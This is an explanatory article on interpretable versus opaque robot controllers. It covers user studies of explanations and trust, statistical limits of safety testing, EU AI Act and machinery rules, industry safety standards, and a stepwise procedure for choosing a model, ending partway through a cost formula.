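But the operator was also the last person who could stop a bad action. Without an operator, engineers have to find faults in advance, which is easier if they can read the policy. Reading the grid-world tree, for example, shows that it never checks for its goal. More autonomy is therefore also a reason to choose models that people can inspect.

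The breadth of the task largely determines which consideration matters more. The fenced arm with six inputs encounters few unexpected situations, so it gains little from a large network. High autonomy is then a good reason to keep its policy readable. For a household robot that works alone, both considerations are strong, and no available model satisfies both. The company can then make part of the robot readable, or reduce its autonomy by having it ask before taking risky actions.

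A robot also needs less capability if it can safely stop and wait whenever its readable policy doesn't cover a situation, though someone then has to restart it. A warehouse arm can do this with little disruption, but a robot helping someone out of a bath can't safely stop and wait.

When a robot has little autonomy, an opaque model can be acceptable because a person checks what the robot does. This works only if that person can predict the robot's behavior well enough to step in at the right moment, so it matters whether explanations improve those predictions.

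### The medicine-bottle experiment

*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) measured performance and explainability separately in one robot, which had to open medicine bottles with safety caps. A robot can't learn this from video alone, because a camera doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing.

The researchers recorded 64 demonstrations of people opening bottles while wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. The bottles had an ordinary cap in 29 demonstrations, a cap that has to be pushed and twisted in 23, and a cap that has to be pinched at certain points in 12. The robot learned two models from these demonstrations.

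The symbolic model is a grammar. It determines which actions can follow each other, such as "approach, grasp, push, twist, pull", just as the grammar of a language does for words. It also gives each branch a probability, and a person can read it as a diagram.

The touch model is a set of small neural networks. The robot's gripper supplies only three force readings, so one network translates them into a summary of what a human hand would have felt. Another then predicts what a person would do next.

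A planner combines the two. In simplified form, it multiplies their probabilities:

```
score(action) = probability from grammar × probability from touch model
```

Suppose the grammar gives 0.6 for pushing and 0.4 for pinching, and the touch model gives 0.1 and 0.3. Multiplying them gives scores of 0.06 for pushing and 0.12 for pinching, so the robot pinches, although the grammar alone would have made it push. The real planner scores whole sequences of actions, so the grammar can rule out a movement that makes no sense after the previous ones.

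Edmonds and colleagues tested the grammar, the touch model and the combination on five bottles, with 31 attempts per bottle. Three bottles came from the demonstrations, and two were new. Over all attempts, the combination did significantly better than either part alone, while the two parts did about equally well. The grammar did slightly better than the touch model on the ordinary cap from the demonstrations, but the touch model did better on the pinch cap, because information about forces is critical for unlocking it. On the new bottles, the grammar did about as well as on similar familiar ones, but the touch model did much worse.

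The researchers then showed videos of the robot to 150 people in five groups of 30. Everyone watched it open a bottle once and fail once. One group saw only the video, and each of the others also saw one kind of explanation. The participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt without any explanation and repeatedly predicted the next action from a list of eight. The *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (2019) give the averages:

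| Explanation | Trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Grammar, shown step by step | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces on the gripper, shown live | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Grammar and forces together | **82.6** | **64.4%** |
| Written summary after the attempt | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, so people could predict the robot fairly well just from watching it. The step-by-step grammar display improved people's trust and their predictions, and also showing the forces made almost no further difference. Showing the forces alone did not significantly improve trust or predictions.

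The evidence is stronger for prediction than for trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and some of these may look significant by chance. A standard correction for this requires a p-value below 0.005. The two grammar displays still beat no explanation on prediction, with p-values of 0.002 and 0.004. No difference in trust is significant after the correction, as the smallest p-value is 0.019.

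A person can predict a robot's behavior accurately without trusting it, for example by foreseeing that it is about to drop something. Edmonds and colleagues nevertheless treat correct prediction as a second measure of trust. In their study, people who read the written summary predicted better than those given no explanation (p = 0.036, so this may be chance) but trusted the robot no more. The summary would still be useful to someone who has to decide when to step in.

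The researchers conclude that the parts of a robot that make people trust it are not necessarily the parts that make it succeed. Their best example is the pinch cap, where the touch model was the more successful part but the force display did little to increase trust. Over all five bottles, though, the two parts performed about equally well. The force display was also limited. It coloured the gripper from green to red as the pressure rose, which showed what went into the touch model but not how the model chose an action. A better explanation of the same model might have increased trust more.

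The experiment is encouraging for designers considering a hybrid, because the grammar, which is the readable part, made the robot easier to predict and also improved its success rate. But the robot did only one kind of job, and the researchers had programmed its basic actions by hand. A grammar for a whole kitchen would need far more actions, some of them hard to name.

### Explanations during the work

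Participants in the study by Edmonds and colleagues only had to watch, but people who work alongside a robot have to divide their attention between the explanation and the job.

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), a separate project from the ICCT, had people build a house in Minecraft with a simulated robot that gathered materials and made some of the parts. The robot's policy was two hand-designed decision trees with four leaves each, about as readable as a policy can be. Participants saw no explanation, a short phrase giving the trees' current output, or the complete trees with the active branches highlighted.

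In the first study, 48 people watched the game and answered questions every two minutes. The explanations helped them answer the harder questions, about how the robot made decisions and what it would do next. They did not help with questions about what was happening at that moment, probably because people could already see that on the screen.

In the second study, in which people played, novices benefited from explanations, but the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations than without, which Paleja and colleagues attribute to the attention that explanations require. The trees were already tiny, so a simpler policy would hardly have solved this. Letting people study the policy before the job starts might help, which is possible with a readable policy but not with explanations that a separate method generates during the job.

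Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, studied a real arm under *shared autonomy*, where a person and a robot control the same movement. The person steers with a joystick, the robot guesses which object the person wants, and the system blends the two:

movement = (1 − α) × person's input + α × robot's input

The weight α on the robot's command, between 0 and 1, grows with the robot's confidence in its guess about what the person wants. Suppose the person pushes the joystick left at full speed (−1) towards a cup, but the robot has guessed that they want a bottle on the right (+1), with α at 0.7. The result is 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × (+1) = 0.4, so the arm moves right. Without an explanation, the person can't tell whether the joystick is faulty or the robot has guessed wrong.

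Twenty-five people used the arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling from a cluttered table. They did each task without assistance, with assistance but no explanation, and with assistance and each of four displays. Each display either showed or spoke the robot's best guess alone or several guesses with confidence levels.

With each of the four displays, the robot's guess matched the person's goal more of the time and changed less often. No display was significantly better than the others on either measure, so people needed to know the robot's goal but gained nothing measurable from the confidence levels.

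Trust rose significantly only with the simplest visual display, a box around the guessed object, and only in the recycling task, where it went from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale. The other displays improved cooperation without a significant rise in trust, so a company that judged them by a trust questionnaire would have discarded useful explanations.

Preferences depended on how crowded the scene was. The visual display with all the confidence levels was the choice of 52% of participants for the shelves but only 16% for the recycling, where 48% preferred the single box. Spoken confidence levels were unpopular in both tasks, and one participant found them so distracting that they couldn't concentrate at all. The participants came from a university campus and had an average age of 28. Belsare and colleagues leave it to future work to test people with motor impairments, who may need such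 an arm most.

The box shows the same guess that the controller uses to move the arm, so it accurately reflects the robot's goal. A VLA's written subtask isn't guaranteed to do this. But the box is a very modest explanation, because it doesn't show why the robot guessed the bottle, and the guess comes from a neural network vision system.

### Trust that matches reliability

Raising people's trust in a robot helps only if they trusted it too little before. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of AI for examining skin lesions, argues that the aim should be *calibrated* trust, or trust that matches the system's actual capability in the conditions users encounter. Too much trust leads people to rely on a robot when it is likely to fail, while too little leads them to waste time checking work it does well.

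Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of familiar tasks and 60% of unfamiliar ones. Each failure costs €100, and paying someone to watch costs €15 per task and prevents the failure. It makes sense to watch the unfamiliar tasks, where failures would otherwise cost an average of €40 per task, but not the familiar ones, where they would cost €10.

| What the owner expects | What the owner does | Average cost per task |
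|---|---|---|
| 90% on familiar tasks, 60% on unfamiliar ones | Watches the unfamiliar tasks | €12.50 |
| 75% on every task | Watches everything | €15 |
| 90% on every task | Watches nothing | €25 |

The owner who expects 75% is right on average but can't tell familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. An explanation that raises this expectation to 90% for every task increases trust and costs the owner €10 per task. A better explanation would show which tasks are unfamiliar, and the owner would then trust the robot less on those.

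The medicine-bottle study can't show whether its explanations made people's ratings of the robot more or less accurate. All five groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the robot was no more reliable for the people who rated it ten points higher.

The evidence on whether explanations raise trust is mixed. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), trust depended on how explainable the robot was and how clearly its behaviour revealed its intentions. *Who Should I Believe?* (2025) tested a healthcare robot that contradicts a person's memory, and found that making it more transparent or sociable changed none of five trust scores. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports that people who were more satisfied with a robot's explanations also trusted it more. That is only a correlation, and people can be satisfied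 with a false explanation.

Some explanations may raise trust regardless of their content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging what they said, and so relied too much on the AI. The paper recommends making users do some checking, such as asking them why the AI might be wrong. A robot's manner can have a similar effect. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people first searched for clues with a robot, then received its answers to a series of puzzles without learning which were right. The study found that people trust a robot that pays attention to them even if it is wrong.

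This is a problem for Papagni and Koeszegi's view that plausibility should be the main goal of an explanation. They rightly note that every explanation leaves something out, and that a complete account is useless if the listener can't understand it. But an incomplete explanation can still be true. If a robot's explanations only have to satisfy the listener, they can be just as convincing when the robot is about to fail, which is when the listener most needs a reason to doubt it.

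A track record is a more direct guide to reliability. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 112 people online and 14 in person to judge robots that run on foundation models. The online participants saw real results for 16 tasks, with an average success rate of about 66%. People trusted the robot more when its success rate was higher, as calibrated trust requires. They also valued descriptions of how the robot tends to fail, which a success rate alone doesn't provide. For example, an owner who knows that the robot may drop a vase can stand ready to catch it.

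People also wanted the robot to estimate its chances on tasks it had never tried. In the study, these "estimates" were real test results, so they were always accurate. A robot in someone's home would have to produce its own, and an overconfident estimate would cause the misplaced trust it was meant to prevent. Still, counting a robot's successes doesn't require understanding its model. For a user deciding how closely to watch, an opaque robot with an accurate record may be easier to judge than an interpretable robot with no record. An engineer who wants to know why the robot drops vases needs more than the record.

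People also update their trust by watching, though not always accurately. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched a robot pick up and place objects, then bet money on either its next attempt or a coin toss. After a failure, successful attempts restored the robot's perceived reliability without any apology or explanation. By comparison, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that a robot's expressions after an error made people feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in its abilities.

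In the betting study, mistakes also did less damage than slips or lapses, and people took some mistakes for successes. In research on human error, a mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended, a slip is a right plan carried out badly, and a lapse is a forgotten step. A VLA that smoothly picks up the tomato sauce when asked for BBQ sauce has made something like a mistake. If these results carry over, the competent-looking movement will make people too forgiving of a fault that broad models are prone to. Showing the robot's intended target before it moves would make the fault easier to notice.

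Most of this evidence comes from people looking at screens, which may not show how they would behave near a real robot. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (Dallas, Getachew and colleagues, 2026), 28 people guarded computer servers in two buildings with the help of two patrol robots, which sent alerts about intruders. Half worked on a real campus and half in a computer replica of it. Neither trust scores nor performance differed significantly between the two groups.

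Their behaviour did differ. People in the replica tended to patrol and described the robots as assistants. Those on the real campus mostly stayed in the monitoring room, watched the robots' cameras and wanted to see intruders for themselves before an alert arrived. One called the robots "glorified security cameras". Questionnaires would not have shown this difference, which determines how much work the robots save. A company could find out how far people rely on a robot by recording how often they check its work, and whether they check more often on the tasks where it fails.

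## What safety assurance, standards and laws require

A company can adjust how closely its staff watch a robot as they learn where it fails, but before selling the robot or using it around the public, the company also has to convince other people that the controller is safe. It can do this by inspecting the controller or using software to prove that it has certain properties, and it can also test the controller and count the failures. Inspection and proof require a model that someone can analyse, while testing works on any model, so the safety case for an opaque controller depends heavily on how much testing can show.

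### Three million clean trials

The first rule in the fenced arm's policy is to stop if the gate is open. An engineer who reads this rule knows that the policy will output "stop" whenever the gate sensor reports an open gate, even for combinations of the other inputs that nobody has tried. If the engineer couldn't read the policy, they would have to test this behavior by opening the gate repeatedly.

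Suppose the policy fails with probability p in each trial. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes such a run only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Trials without a harmful failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time at one minute per trial |
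|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 50 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.7 years |

A hundred robots could complete the trials in the last row in about three weeks. If one trial ends in a harmful failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company would need 4.7 million trials in total to support the same claim.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Running the same 100 scenes 30,000 times each gives three million trials, but they aren't independent because they cover only 100 scenes. Unrepresentative trials can be just as misleading. Suppose a robot meets a child in 1% of its real jobs, causes harm in one in 1,000 of those, and is otherwise safe. Its true failure rate is one in 100,000. If the test site has no children, the bound calculated from three million trials without harm will be at least ten times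 too low. A simulator makes it easy to run many trials, but the bound then applies only to the simulated world.

A software update can invalidate all earlier test trials, because retraining may change every weight in a network, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviour has changed. A company that updates its model monthly and wants to show a failure rate of one in a million trials after each update needs about 70 robots running trials day and night.

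Most test results for a readable policy can remain valid after the policy is changed. If an engineer changes one leaf of a decision tree, every recorded trial that never reached that leaf would have gone the same way with the new tree. If 2% of the three million trials reached it, the company has to replace only those 60,000, provided that it can recreate the situations in them.

Splitting the safety case between two components can also reduce the number of trials needed. If 3,000 trials show that a network proposes a harmful action less than once in 1,000 attempts, and 3,000 more show that a separate checker misses fewer than one in 1,000 such actions, then harmful actions get past the checker less than once in a million attempts. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the two components fail independently, which they don't if both rely on the same camera and fog obscures its view.

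A formal proof covers every state within its assumptions, and a computer can often repeat it after an update, but someone first has to write down the property to be proved. "Stop if the gate is open" is easy to write, but nobody can write "never move towards a child" as a condition on pixels. Software can check small neural networks, though the time needed rises steeply with their size. The proof about the gate also doesn't cover a broken gate sensor, which the company still has to test. Bellone and colleagues therefore want designers of self-driving cars to use both simulation and formal verification, even when the car has readable modules.

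Testing can therefore replace inspection where failures do little harm, trials are quick and the model rarely changes. For rare, serious harms, testing soon becomes impractical unless something else limits what the network can do.

### What the main rules demand

None of the main rules for robots bans opaque models outright. They differ in what a company has to provide alongside the model:

| Rule | Readable model | Explanation | Logs of what the robot did | Evidence of safe performance |
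|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | No | Enough to interpret the output | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, right to explanation | No | Yes, of certain decisions about people | No | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No | Planned actions, for some machines | Yes, for some machines | Yes |
| IEEE 7001 | No | At higher levels | At higher levels | No |
| ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (cars) | No | No | No | Yes |
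| ISO 10218 (industrial robots) | No | No | No | Yes, for safety functions |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | Nearly: code must trace to requirements | No | No | Yes |

The standards in the last four rows are not laws in themselves. Companies follow them because customers demand it or because regulators accept them as evidence.

### Which robots the AI Act covers

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if Annex III lists its use, such as hiring and managing workers, policing or border control. It can also be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, and EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product.

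The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed both the dates and the coverage. It postponed the duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027 and those for products to 2 August 2028. It also moved machinery to a part of the Act, Section B of Annex I, where the detailed duties do not apply directly. Cars and aircraft were already there. As a result, most of the robots people think of first get their AI rules through other laws:

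| Robot | Where its AI duties come from | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot | The AI Act, as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory or warehouse robot | Additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| Self-driving car | EU vehicle rules | As the EU updates those rules |
| Aircraft or certified drone | EU aviation rules | As the EU updates those rules |
| Any robot whose output a company uses to rate its workers | The AI Act, under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |

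A warehouse robot can appear in two rows. Machinery law covers its movements, but if the company uses the robot's records to decide which workers are too slow, that use can fall under Annex III.

The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that only improves convenience, efficiency or performance, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A network that swings a heavy arm near people probably counts as a safety component, even if its maker describes it as a productivity tool, but one that only decides which parcel to sort first probably doesn't. The classification is less clear when an independent safety stop makes the network's failures harmless. A manufacturer could argue that the network is then not a safety component, which would be a legal reason to add the stop as well as a technical one.

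High-risk systems sold before the new dates come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. For a surgical robot sold in early 2028, a large enough model update could therefore trigger new legal duties as well as new tests. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

Companies also lack most of the technical standards meant to make the duties concrete. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. Until the rest appear, each manufacturer has to work out for itself how transparent a robot needs to be.

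### Logs, instructions and a stop button

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, the logs must help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and monitor its operation. The logs must be kept for at least six months, according to *Obligations on providers* by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

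The Act does not specify which data to record, as *Record-keeping* points out, and the choice matters for a robot. A two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers for each of 50 movement steps per second produces about 15 gigabytes of commands in six months of eight-hour days. Storing images from its four cameras twice a second over the same period would take about 25 terabytes before compression. If a company keeps only the commands, an investigator can check where the arms went but not whether a person was in view. Such a log would probably contain too little for the first of the Act's purposes.

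The duty to inform is more closely related to explainability. The amended text of *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the company using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's tested level of accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The maker of an opaque model can therefore comply without making the model readable, and possibly without a post-hoc explanation, if users can interpret the output in some other way.

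The duty to report foreseeable weaknesses may be more demanding for a VLA. If a maker knows that its robot tends to pick up the usual object regardless of the request, it should say so in the instructions, alongside the success rate. A maker that never varied the request in its tests might not know about this weakness, but could still have trouble arguing that it was unforeseeable.

Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the 2025 paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, overseers must be able, among other things, to understand the system's capacities and limitations and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that they must be able to disregard or reverse the output and to halt the system "in a safe state", which for a robot may take more than cutting the power.

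Overseers may use whatever tools are available to help them interpret the output. A written subtask or a box around the target object might be enough. The Act's introductory notes, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* reproduces, also call, where appropriate, for built-in limits that the system can't override. A checker outside the network fits that description better than an explanation does.

### A right to an explanation, but rarely from a robot

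Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the AI Act's right to an explanation applies when a company or authority uses the output of an Annex III system to make a decision about a person, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. So the right does not cover someone knocked over by a delivery robot. It also excludes Annex III systems for critical infrastructure and systems that are high-risk only as products.

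A worker whose employer cuts their hours because of a warehouse robot's records could use this right. The employer would have to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the robot's weights or why its arm moved left. If the same robot hit the worker, Article 86 would not help, although accident investigations and liability law might.

AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, interprets the article as granting a right to an explanation only where the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does not already provide one.

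It is uncertain when the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts to apply. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the date as 2 August 2026, and the later postponement does not name the chapter that contains Article 86. But the postponement does cover the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk. A company could argue that no Annex III system counts as high-risk before 2 December 2027, so the right has nothing to apply to until then. A person seeking an explanation could answer that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly. Until a court or the Commission settles the point, companies would be unwise to rely on the later date.

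### Machines that must say what they will do

The Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's older machinery directive on 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, includes anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people among its examples of AI with a safety role in machines. The Commission must add requirements to the regulation that reflect the AI Act's high-risk duties, including logging, transparency and oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP cautions that their practical effect will depend on wording the Commission has yet to adopt.

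Even before those additions, the regulation has its own rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work at varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times.
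- Where relevant, the machine must tell operators "what it is going to do and why" in a way they can understand.

The fourth rule is the closest these laws come to a general requirement that robots explain themselves. It covers planned actions, so it favours a robot with a readable plan over one that can be explained only afterwards. It doesn't require the motor control to be readable.

The first rule is hard to apply to broad models because a simple checker can keep an arm inside its movement space but can't easily keep a VLA within its task. A manufacturer that advertises a robot for any household job also has to define the task before anyone can tell whether the robot has exceeded it.

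It is debatable how many learned controllers these rules cover. The term "self-evolving" fits a model that keeps learning after sale better than one whose weights are fixed at the factory. A narrow reading would exclude many VLAs, although the regulation's general safety requirements would still apply to the machine.

### Different levels for different people

IEEE 7001 is a voluntary transparency standard from the engineering association IEEE. Gavriilidis and colleagues cite it for the idea that expert operators, the public and lawmakers need different types of information and amounts of detail. The standard grades a system from level 0 to 5 separately for each group, so a robot can score highly for accident investigators and poorly for bystanders.

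For users, level 1 requires information about how the system works and what it will do in example situations. Level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, users can ask for a brief explanation of what the robot has just done, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. Level 5 requires continuous explanations that adapt to the user. The standard does not set the level a robot must reach, but a buyer can put the levels in a contract or a designer can use them as targets.

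A post-hoc method can meet the higher levels. Gavriilidis and colleagues used a surrogate model to generate sentences for robot boats, and these are the type of explanation that level 3 describes. But the standard defines transparency as honest information about the causes of behaviour, so a system that produces convincing but false explanations should not pass. An assessor therefore has to test whether the explanations are faithful, as well as check that the robot has a button for requesting them.

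### Cars, factory robots and aircraft

Safety standards for vehicles, industrial robots and aircraft are older than modern robot learning, and they treat hardware and software differently. Hardware wears out and fails at random times, so engineers can estimate a failure rate from its components. Software does not wear out, and the same input in the same state normally produces the same fault each time. The standards therefore rely on how carefully engineers specify, write and test it.

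ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Ratings run from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. A fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation is rated B if almost any driver could correct it, but D if there is no driver who can take over. Greater autonomy therefore raises the standard that the same software has to meet.

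A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a camera system mistaking a white lorry for the sky. This is the more common problem with learned perception. Both standards require a systematic search for hazards and evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A readable "glass-box" model makes such evidence easier to produce, but neither standard requires one, although Bellone and colleagues write that companies need such models to comply with both. A companion document from 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, specifically covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including machine learning, which would make little sense if the other standards ruled out neural networks.

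The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, concentrates on safety functions, such as stopping when someone enters the work area or limiting speed and force. These functions must often meet "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/n rule, one robot would have to run continuously for about 340 years to show this through testing alone. Manufacturers instead use well-understood components, duplicate the critical ones and calculate the failure rate. The network that decides how to grip a part can remain opaque as long as the safety functions work regardless of what the network does.

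Aircraft rules are much stricter. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and all the code back to a requirement. At the strictest level, tests must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the result. These checks suit rule-based programs but reveal little about a neural network, because its code is mostly multiplication and addition, and its behaviour depends on weights that don't correspond to individual requirements.

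The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published guidance on machine learning, and the 2024 edition covers systems that assist or work with a crew. It calls for explanations that the crew can use and for "learning assurance", which means evidence about the data, the training and how well the model generalises. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

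Suppose a company has trained a network to find clear ground in camera images, and its warehouse robots use the network to choose where to put down pallets. The robots have used it for four million hours without a harmful failure, which gives an upper bound of 0.75 harmful failures per million hours. In the warehouse, the network could pass a safety assessment with a much shorter record, because a separate laser scanner and brake stop the robot if someone is in the way. The assessor examines the scanner and the brake, and a bad choice by the network wastes a few minutes.

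Now the company puts the same network in an unpiloted aircraft to choose emergency landing sites. No brake can stop the aircraft in mid-air, so a wrong choice may be fatal. The bound from the warehouse trials is 750 times too high for a catastrophic failure, and those trials took place indoors, so they aren't representative. An engineer also can't identify the weights that implement "never choose an occupied field". The network would have a better chance of approval under EASA's guidance if it only suggested sites to a pilot, but the pilot would then need to know why it suggested one field over another, in time to choose.

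## Choosing a model for a given application

With the same weights, the landing network was safe enough for a warehouse but not for an aircraft, so a designer has to choose a model for one particular job. Writers on the subject disagree about whether to start with a readable model, the model with the best proven results, or the details of the job.

### What should come first

Rudin starts with an interpretable model when the stakes are high. For certain high-stakes decisions, she suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule, which requires anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same job. The weaker rule still allows a black box, but only after someone has tried interpretable methods.

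*Opting for the technical solution*, a guideline from the EU-funded project PANELFIT, also recommends choosing the more interpretable model when two models do the job equally well. Otherwise, the choice depends on the application. For example, accuracy may matter more in healthcare, and explainability in policing.

Rudin's position is strongest for the parts of a robot that have named inputs and can hurt someone, such as the fenced arm's gate rule, which a network could not improve on. She writes that she has never found a high-stakes application that needs a complete black box. But the applications she lists are in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and none involves guiding a gripper by camera.

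Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that in medicine proven accuracy should come first. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it, more patients will be misdiagnosed. He says a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless another benefit makes up for this harm. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a convincing theory about cancer, until trials showed that the theory was false. London wants hospitals to test each model on the exact task it will do and use it only for that task.

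London also disagrees with the usual lesson drawn from the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as lower risk. He finds no fault with the model, only with using it to decide who needs care most, which is a different question. This is reasonable, but someone first has to notice that the questions differ, which is easier if they can read the model.

London's argument depends on how little doctors know about causes. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers understand the forces well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Some of a robot's tasks resemble medicine and others resemble structural engineering. Engineers can calculate a braking distance from physics, so they have no reason to accept an unexplained one. Nobody has an equally good theory of how to grip a wet plate, so a long record of successful grips is better evidence than an explanation. "Accuracy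 first" therefore suits grasping and perception, as long as trials are quick and failures do little harm. It works badly when the risk is a rare, serious harm, because a company might need millions of trials to show that the harm is rare enough.

Crook and colleagues prefer to decide case by case, based on three groups of factors: the resources for development (such as time, expertise and money), the features a model has to learn, and the risks. The resources and features limit how good a model can get. The risks determine how important performance and explainability each are.

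The approach also treats development as a series of actions over time. The current system keeps causing losses until a better model is ready, so an excellent readable model that arrives two years late can be a worse choice than a mediocre one available now. This approach fits robots well because the same machine can contain a stop rule with six inputs and a network with billions of parameters. Its weakness is that it identifies the factors to weigh but not how much weight each should get, so two teams could agree on all the facts and still choose different models.

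### Six steps

A designer can use all three views, at different stages:

1. List the robot's tasks and the setting in which it will do them.
2. Set hard limits on harm, response time and legal duties.
3. Name each person who needs an explanation and what they need it for.
4. Build the simplest model that might work, and measure how far it falls short.
5. Make only those parts opaque that need to be.
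6. Compare the remaining designs by cost.

The task list should be specific enough to test. "Tidy the kitchen" is too vague, but the team can work out what to put in the test kitchen from "put plates in the dishwasher, in homes with children and pets." The list should also include uses the robot is not intended for.

The hard limits come before the cost comparison so that a low cost can't offset a safety risk. A limit might be "fewer than one serious injury in ten million tasks" or "a new command every 0.1 seconds", and any design that breaks one is ruled out. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed stricter oversight of medical devices the more they do by themselves and the more harm a wrong output could cause. These two criteria are also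 useful when choosing a model for a robot.

For the third step, *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four audiences: AI engineers, specialists in the field, end users, and a group of ethicists, lawmakers and insurers. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) lists the roles people have around a robot: supervisor, operator, mechanic, bystander and teammate. A designer needs both lists, because bystanders appear only in the second and insurers only in the first. The designer should also note how soon each person needs an explanation. If the only person who needs one is an engineer with plenty of time, an opaque model with good logs may be enough.

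In the fourth step, the team should also train a black box, even if it hopes not to use one. Rudin recommends this as a way to find out what performance is possible. She also describes a way to decide how much complexity is worth having, which is to choose the model with the lowest value of

error rate + λ × number of conditions

If the designer sets λ at 0.01, each extra condition has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. For a robot, the failure rate can replace the error rate. The team should choose λ before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust it to favour a model they already like.

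The team also has to measure performance by letting each model control the robot, at least in simulation. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, compared 31 designs for a surgical robot. In one series, they let training change more and more of the network that processes the camera images, and the model's error on recorded demonstrations fell from 0.152 to 0.142. But the version with the lowest error was also the most dangerous when it controlled the simulated robot. Over the series, the share of runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

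For the fifth step, the team can give the readable planner a correct, hand-typed list of objects and see whether the robot succeeds. If it does, only the perception needs a network. If the robot still drops things, the grasping may need one too. Limiting the opaque part this way is better than using one large network with a post-hoc explanation, which, as Rudin points out, gives the engineer two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

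### The cost of a year's work

Several designs may survive the first five steps. A simple formula can compare them:

yearly cost = N × [(1 − s) × c + q × H] + F × t × w

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Tasks per year |
| s | Success rate |
| c | Cost of an ordinary failure |
| q | Chance of harm per task |
| H | Cost of one harm |
| F | Faults per year that someone has to diagnose |
| t | Hours to diagnose each fault |
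| w | Cost of each of those hours |

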